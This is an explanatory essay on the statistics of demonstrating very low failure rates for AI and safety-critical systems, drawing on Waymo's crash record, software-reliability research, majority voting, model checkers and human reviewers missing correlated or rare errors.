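Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in their series of operations. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can be 95% confident only that the risk is below 3%.

If the run has one failure, the upper bound on p rises to 4.74 / n, the value of p at which the chance of seeing at most one failure is 5%.

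| Failure rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

If a model fails once in 30,000 trials, testers can claim only that its failure rate is below about one in 6,300. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, they would need about 17,000 more trials without a failure. Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, however easily the developer achieved it.

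A typical benchmark has a few hundred questions. A perfect score on 500 questions shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%, even if the answer key has no mistakes. Running the same 500 questions sixty times gives 30,000 results, but they aren't independent, because an agent that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong every time.

A model can also be reliable enough and still not pass. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000, a tenth of the maximum allowed, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A model that is not reliable enough can easily pass if developers can keep trying. A model with a true failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing the 30,000 trials without a failure, so if a developer submits ten such models, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

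Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such bounds. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what people already know about the risk, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". This approach is sensible for a routine operation with a long history, but it helps much less when the required rate is far below anything testers can observe, because the answer comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.

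### A billion hours

Two papers from 1993 applied this kind of reasoning to software that controls aircraft and other dangerous machinery. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, treated a program as a black box with a constant chance of failure on each input. They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, one unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 units running together would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

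The aviation standard limits catastrophic failures to one per billion hours. At that rate, a single unit would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing. Under the rule of three, demonstrating that limit requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one unit.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a different route. They also assumed a constant failure rate, but asked what an observer with no prior opinion about that rate should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that the system will run for another t hours is

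t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore takes a billion failure-free hours of testing. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but someone who can test for only a thousand hours and wants to show an even chance of a million must more or less believe in that chance before testing begins.

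Fixing faults during testing doesn't make the method workable, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and those that cause rare failures remain. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend from another program to their target of one failure in a billion 10-hour missions, and found that the last fault alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

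The waits are this long only if testers run few copies and the tests are slow. A developer who ran a million copies of a program could collect three billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledged that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but argued that the doubt then moves to the test equipment, including whatever decides whether an answer is right. To show that a model makes only one error in a billion answers, testers would need realistic inputs and a marking method that almost never misses an error.

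Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for the first failure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. The exception could apply to an AI model that makes only a few important decisions a day, provided someone can check its answers quickly enough.

Conventional software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidance from that period that set no numerical limit for software errors, because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. Regulators instead approved the software on the basis of good development practice. So it is unfair to single out AI for lacking a demonstrated rate of one failure per billion hours, though conventional programs are usually easier to inspect than neural networks.

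### Hundreds of millions of miles

Human drivers have fatal crashes far more often than airliners have catastrophic failures per hour, so demonstrating that a driverless car is at least as safe takes less testing. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated the number of miles, n, that cars must drive without a death to show at confidence C that they are at least as safe:

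n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death. At 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

The calculation assumes the same risk on every mile, no deaths, and a human death rate that is known exactly. That rate covers all types of motor vehicle and road. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers and testers wanted to estimate their death rate to within 20%, they would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same calculation for injuries requires only 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

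At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the distance in RAND's example. Waymo reached that total by putting the cars into service before they had driven the distance needed for the demonstration.

### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences.

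| Crash involving | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Chance alone can't explain reductions this large. The first is between about 79% and 85% and the second between about 85% and 99%, counting only random variation in Waymo's own crashes.

The choice of comparison matters more. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers on surface streets in the counties where it operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Those drivers include drunk and tired people and people in old cars. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would fall to about 74%, which is still large.

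The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with claims for human-driven cars. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the human-driven cars explains very little of the difference.

Waymo did the main analysis itself and benefits from the result. However, it used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, published its data, and described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also did an independent study covering about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

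That study counted all crashes serious enough to report to the police, and its data ended in 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's own later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two results cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict.

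Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. By the rule of three, even if its cars had been in no fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles would only put the death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is the national rate for human drivers. The sharp fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but that is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

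### Failures that the average hides

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 the week before. Another had apparently tried to drive around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

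Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only to California. It had been offering them in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Similar incidents in May had led to restrictions and corrective measures, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them driving into highway construction zones. The November incidents show that those measures did not fully work. By 30 November the company had issued two more recalls on the same day, one of them before it had a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

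The freeway incidents don't affect the 82% figure because the analysis excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison. Waymo also says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't count as crashes even if the analysis covered freeways.

A crash rate averaged over every mile can still hide a dangerous condition. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, and that a car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere. The closures raise its overall crash rate by only about 1%. That may be acceptable to passengers as a group, but construction workers face nearly all of the extra risk.

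### When past trials stop counting

Strictly, a record of running without failure applies only to the version of the system that was running. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They cite evidence that the reliability of some large programs levels off after a long history of repairs, because each new repair is as likely to do harm as good. That evidence comes from conventional programs and may not apply to retrained models.

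Waymo pools the data from all its software versions, since each version alone has too few miles. Suppose its cars drive 5 million miles a week and it changes the software every eight weeks, so each version covers 40 million miles. If one version had no deaths, Waymo could show only that that version's death rate was below 7.5 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human rate. Pooling is reasonable if new versions are rarely worse than old ones, but the crash data can't quickly confirm this. The same problem affects language models, which developers replace every few months.

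A failure rate describes a system in a particular environment. We can infer little about how Waymo's cars would do on freeways from their record on city streets, or about how a chatbot would do with emergency doctors from its record with office workers. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to use a program's reliability in one setting to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between the settings.

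**Shared causes.** Suppose a hospital tests a model on 30,000 scans without a failure, but the scans come from only 30 machines. If the model's failures depend entirely on the machine, the test amounts to 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.01%. Cars with identical software can also fail together, as three did when they entered the same road closure. Human drivers make similar mistakes to one another too, but a software update can introduce a new fault in every car at once.

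### Deploying without proof

Kalra and Paddock recommended regulations that change as evidence comes in. Littlewood and Strigini likewise suggested looser requirements for some systems early in their working life, with an open political decision about how much risk to accept. Their formula can help in deciding how fast to expand the use of such a system. An observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of at least one failure in the next stage at 9% if each stage adds a tenth to all previous use, and at 50% if each stage doubles the total.

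Staged deployment works best when a single failure does limited harm and the existing alternative is poor. Airliner controls meet neither condition. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

Monitoring can reveal a problem before it causes a disaster, because near misses are more common than serious accidents. California's regulator acted on the construction incidents before anyone was hurt. But the same case shows that finding a problem doesn't guarantee that the repair will work. Monitoring also offers little protection if the first failure is a catastrophe.

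Developers can also argue from a system's design by making a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo relies on one to approve each release and uses crash statistics as a later check. Part of its evidence comes from simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations provide evidence about fatal crashes without waiting for more to happen, but they can test only the situations that someone thought to include.

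A good record with earlier products is limited evidence that the next one will meet its target. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1) / (n + 2), assuming no prior opinion. After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next product misses its target. Mathematical proofs can be much stronger evidence, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ.

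Evidence from tests, design and experience together supports stronger claims than testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini thought this combination would still fall several orders of magnitude short of the strictest requirements, although in 2011 they stressed that they had never set one numerical limit for all systems. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they should not rely on standards alone when they can quantify reliability.

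The British nuclear industry's guidelines at the time told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If a plant needed more safety than that, separate protection had to provide it. If an AI model were used in this way, testers would need to demonstrate only a failure rate that testing can establish.

### What would settle the point

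An independent tester could determine whether a model's failure rate is as low as one in 10,000 by using about 30,000 new cases drawn from actual use. The cases would have to come from many sites, with answers that experts had checked more than once. The developer would submit one fixed version of the model and report every earlier attempt at the test. After each update, the tester would repeat enough of the test to detect a serious decline.

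Evidence about deaths in driverless cars may arrive fairly soon. If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the national rate, it would have an 87% chance of recording no more than two deaths in about 580 million miles, roughly twice its total as of June. That would be few enough to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower than the national one. A fair test would use the human death rate on the same roads and count freeways separately.

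No realistic test before deployment could show that a model fails no more than once in a billion hours. Developers would need to show by other means that the model can't cause a catastrophe on its own, or regulators would have to decide how much unproven risk to accept.

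## Whether checking and redundancy can make up for model errors

Engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts by adding spares and checks. AI developers can similarly choose the most common answer from several attempts, or have a program, another model or a person check each answer. How much this helps depends mainly on how often the attempts, or the model and its checker, are wrong on the same cases.

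### Voting among three attempts

Suppose three attempts at a yes-or-no question each go wrong with probability e, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two attempts fail, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three fail, which has probability e³. Adding these gives

error of the vote = 3e² − 2e³

Taking the majority vote of three answers whose errors are independent cuts an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, and one of 1% to about 0.03%. Voting therefore reduces errors by a larger factor for good models than for mediocre ones. It harms a model that is usually wrong, raising an error rate of 60% to about 65%.

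Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a share c of each attempt's errors comes from cases that every attempt gets wrong, such as a scan on which a tumour looks harmless. Those make up c × e of all cases, and the vote gets them wrong no matter how many attempts it includes.

| Share of errors common to all attempts | Vote of three, if each errs 10% of the time | Vote of three, if each errs 1% of the time | Floor for any number of votes, at 1% |
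|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.03% | 0 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 0.31% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 0.51% | 0.5% |

If a fraction c of a model's errors are shared by all its attempts, voting among those attempts can cut the error rate by at most a factor of 1/c. For example, if a tenth of the errors are shared, no number of attempts can cut the error rate more than tenfold. To get from one error in 100 to one in a billion by voting alone, at most one error in ten million could be shared.

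### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they had separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

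Most versions were very reliable, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one version. For example, more than one programmer covered only one of the two angles that show three points lie on a straight line.

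Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent repeat with AI agents in place of the students found the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and had each write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs drew the wrong circle around three points, in all three languages.

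Voting still reduced the average number of failures in a million from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for most of that improvement. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting was good at removing a fault that only one program had, but the worst trio still failed 419 times, because two of its members could share the mistake about the circle.

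### How often models make the same mistake

Language models learn from overlapping text, so their errors may overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used three collections of answers: 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and 20 models rating 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

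| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies with different designs. If that pattern continues, the share of errors that models have in common will grow as they improve, and voting will become less useful as the remaining errors become rare. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the pattern. The figures also don't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question.

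Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same question. This happened on 5.2% of the questions in MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 7.9% of coding problems, and 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without answer options. Neither a vote nor a program that picks the best model for each question can get these right, because no model gave the right answer. The mathematics figure is based on only 17 such questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

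Even when some model has the right answer, a majority vote may not select it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote scored 84.3%. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Statisticians can express this overlap as a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

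k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a φ of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes the panel worth 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and "right" meant agreeing with the majority of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves. Panels may well do better on questions with clear answers.

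Asking one model the same question many times and averaging its answers removes only random error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), each model's repeated estimates scattered independently around its own average, so averaging them cancelled the scatter. But the averages of different models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65 to 0.83. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of models chosen for their differences gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though never by more than 4.3 per 100 questions.

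### A million steps without an error

The best result for voting comes from a task on which errors were almost independent. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of the moves right would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

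They used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for each move. Each call received only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned one move and the new position. Leaving out the longer history avoided the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. The system discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since these were wrong more often. It sampled answers for each move until one was k votes ahead of every other.

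If each vote is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, the chance of completing s steps is

(1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

If each vote has a 99.9% chance of being correct, requiring a two-vote lead before each move gives a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle, and requiring a three-vote lead gives a 99.9% chance. Meyerson and colleagues required a three-vote lead, and the system made every move correctly.

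The cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. At the same accuracy, a lead of two votes is enough for a thousand steps, three for a million and four for a billion. The run still took at least three calls per move, or over three million in all. These figures depend on keeping the steps small. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, whole answers would be right so rarely that the cost would rise more than 10,000-fold.

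The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt gave a strategy with only one right move at each step, so votes could match exactly. The researchers could also calculate the right moves, which let them measure the model's accuracy beforehand and choose k. They acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle too, but their aim was to test whether models can follow instructions for a very long time.

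Even here, errors were not fully independent. One move needed 18 votes because the model kept proposing the same illegal moves. If a wrong answer had been more likely than the right one at that step, more votes would have made failure more likely. Nobody has yet divided a job such as diagnosing a patient into steps that each have one correct answer that the model is likely to give. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important problems can be divided this way.

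### Answers that a program can check

Voting is unnecessary if a program can recognise a right answer. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows from fixed rules. A model that produces a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts on average needs about 4,600 attempts for a 99% chance of success. The failed attempts use time and money but do no other harm, because Lean rejects them. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended, so a person still has to check it.

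The same procedure is dangerous with a checker that makes mistakes. Suppose a share q of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − q)f / (q + (1 − q)f)

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are wrong, if f is 1 in 1,000 |
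|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

On hard problems, then, repeated attempts mostly raise the chance of producing a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Software tests can also miss errors because they cover only some inputs. All 48 programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment passed 200 tests, but 21 later failed. A program with the most common number of failures, around 420 in a million, would pass all 200 tests about 92% of the time.

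### Models that check models

Where no program can decide, developers often use a second model. Suppose two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 10% and ρ is 0.3, this comes to 3.7%, compared with 1% for independent errors. If p is 1%, it comes to 0.31%, compared with 0.01%. The second term dominates when errors are rare, so adding a second model whose errors are this correlated can cut errors only about threefold, however good both models are.

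Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied the general version of this formula to 15 open-weight models. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. These models erred often, and the same drop in correlation would matter more for models that rarely err.

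Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some of the errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. They asked both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, both must be wrong about one of them. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their written answers, depending on the data. The other errors were consistent, so the method could not distinguish them from correct answers.

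### How well people catch AI errors

Many developers rely on people as the last check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which depended mainly on human evaluation.

People catch many errors when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of medical note-taking software, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a little less than the tenfold reduction that would add one nine of reliability. Reviewers find omissions particularly hard to spot because nothing on the page is wrong.

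Human checkers do much worse when they trust the system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were also less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none.

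A person who follows the AI's wrong advice makes the same error, even if the two would have failed on different cases working separately. Having the person record an answer before seeing the AI's might preserve some independence, but it adds work. If the AI is right often enough, it can still improve the combined result, as it did in the Swedish screening trial.

The radiologists saw wrong advice in almost a third of the later cases, so the experiment doesn't show how well people notice a rare error. Research on other tasks suggests that people are worse at spotting rare things. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people were more likely to miss targets as the targets became less common. In one experiment, they missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Adding reviewers didn't help there because, by the voting formula,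 a majority vote is less accurate than a single voter when each voter is usually wrong.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people overseeing an AI agent. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a warning keeps people alert only briefly. Participants often felt very confident after missing a defect, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not reveal the problem.

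As a model improves, reviewers see fewer errors and may catch a smaller share of them. In critical uses, this would offset part of the model's improvement. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 12% to 50%, the final error rate falls only from 1.2% to 0.5%.

### Which critical uses allow checking

How far checking can help depends on whether anyone can recognise a wrong output, whether there is time to do so, and whether anyone can undo a mistake that gets through.

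| Use | Can someone recognise a wrong output? | Is there time? | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Yes, with a program | Yes | Yes |
| Software released in stages | Partly, with tests and review | Usually | Often, but not a leak of private data |
| Draft medical note | Partly; omissions are hard to see | Minutes | Yes, until someone acts on it |
| Screening mammogram | Partly, with a second reader or further scans | Yes | A false alarm, yes; a missed cancer, often not |
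| Driving | Only partly, with other sensors | A fraction of a second | No |
| Controlling an airliner | Dangerous commands, partly; wrong judgement, much less | Often very little | Sometimes, before the aircraft is in danger |

Checking is much more useful when a system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. If two independent attempts at a yes-or-no question each fail 1% of the time, both are wrong in only 0.01% of cases, and the system stops in another 2%. This error rate is lower than that of a majority vote among three attempts. Stopping works for a train, which can wait at a red signal, but an aircraft in flight needs another system to take over.

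Developers can also use a model at a stage where its outputs are easier to check, so that not every output has to be right. For example, if a model writes an aircraft's control program before a flight, engineers have months to examine the program, and the finished program contains no model. They would have almost no time to check the outputs of a model that flew the aircraft directly.

### What would settle the point

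The most useful measurement is the share of a model's real errors that its checker misses. By the rule of three, a checker that catches 300 out of 300 representative errors probably misses fewer than 1%. If the model fails once in 100 cases, the whole system's error rate would then be near one in 10,000. Collecting 300 natural errors from such a model takes about 30,000 cases with known answers, so the first test needs about as many cases as testing the whole system directly. But developers could reuse the errors to compare many checkers. Planted errors take less work to produce, though reviewers may spot them more easily than real ones.

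Human reviewers would need to see these errors as rarely as they occur in practice, mixed into months of ordinary work, without knowing which cases are tests. Researchers should repeat the measurement for each generation of models. As models improve, the system's error rate will fall by the same factor as the model's if checkers keep catching the same share of errors, and by less if they catch a smaller share.

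Such tests still could not show that a system meets the strictest reliability requirements. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at extremely low failure rates. For these uses, designers would need a check simple enough to prove correct, or a system that stays safe when both the model and its checker are wrong.
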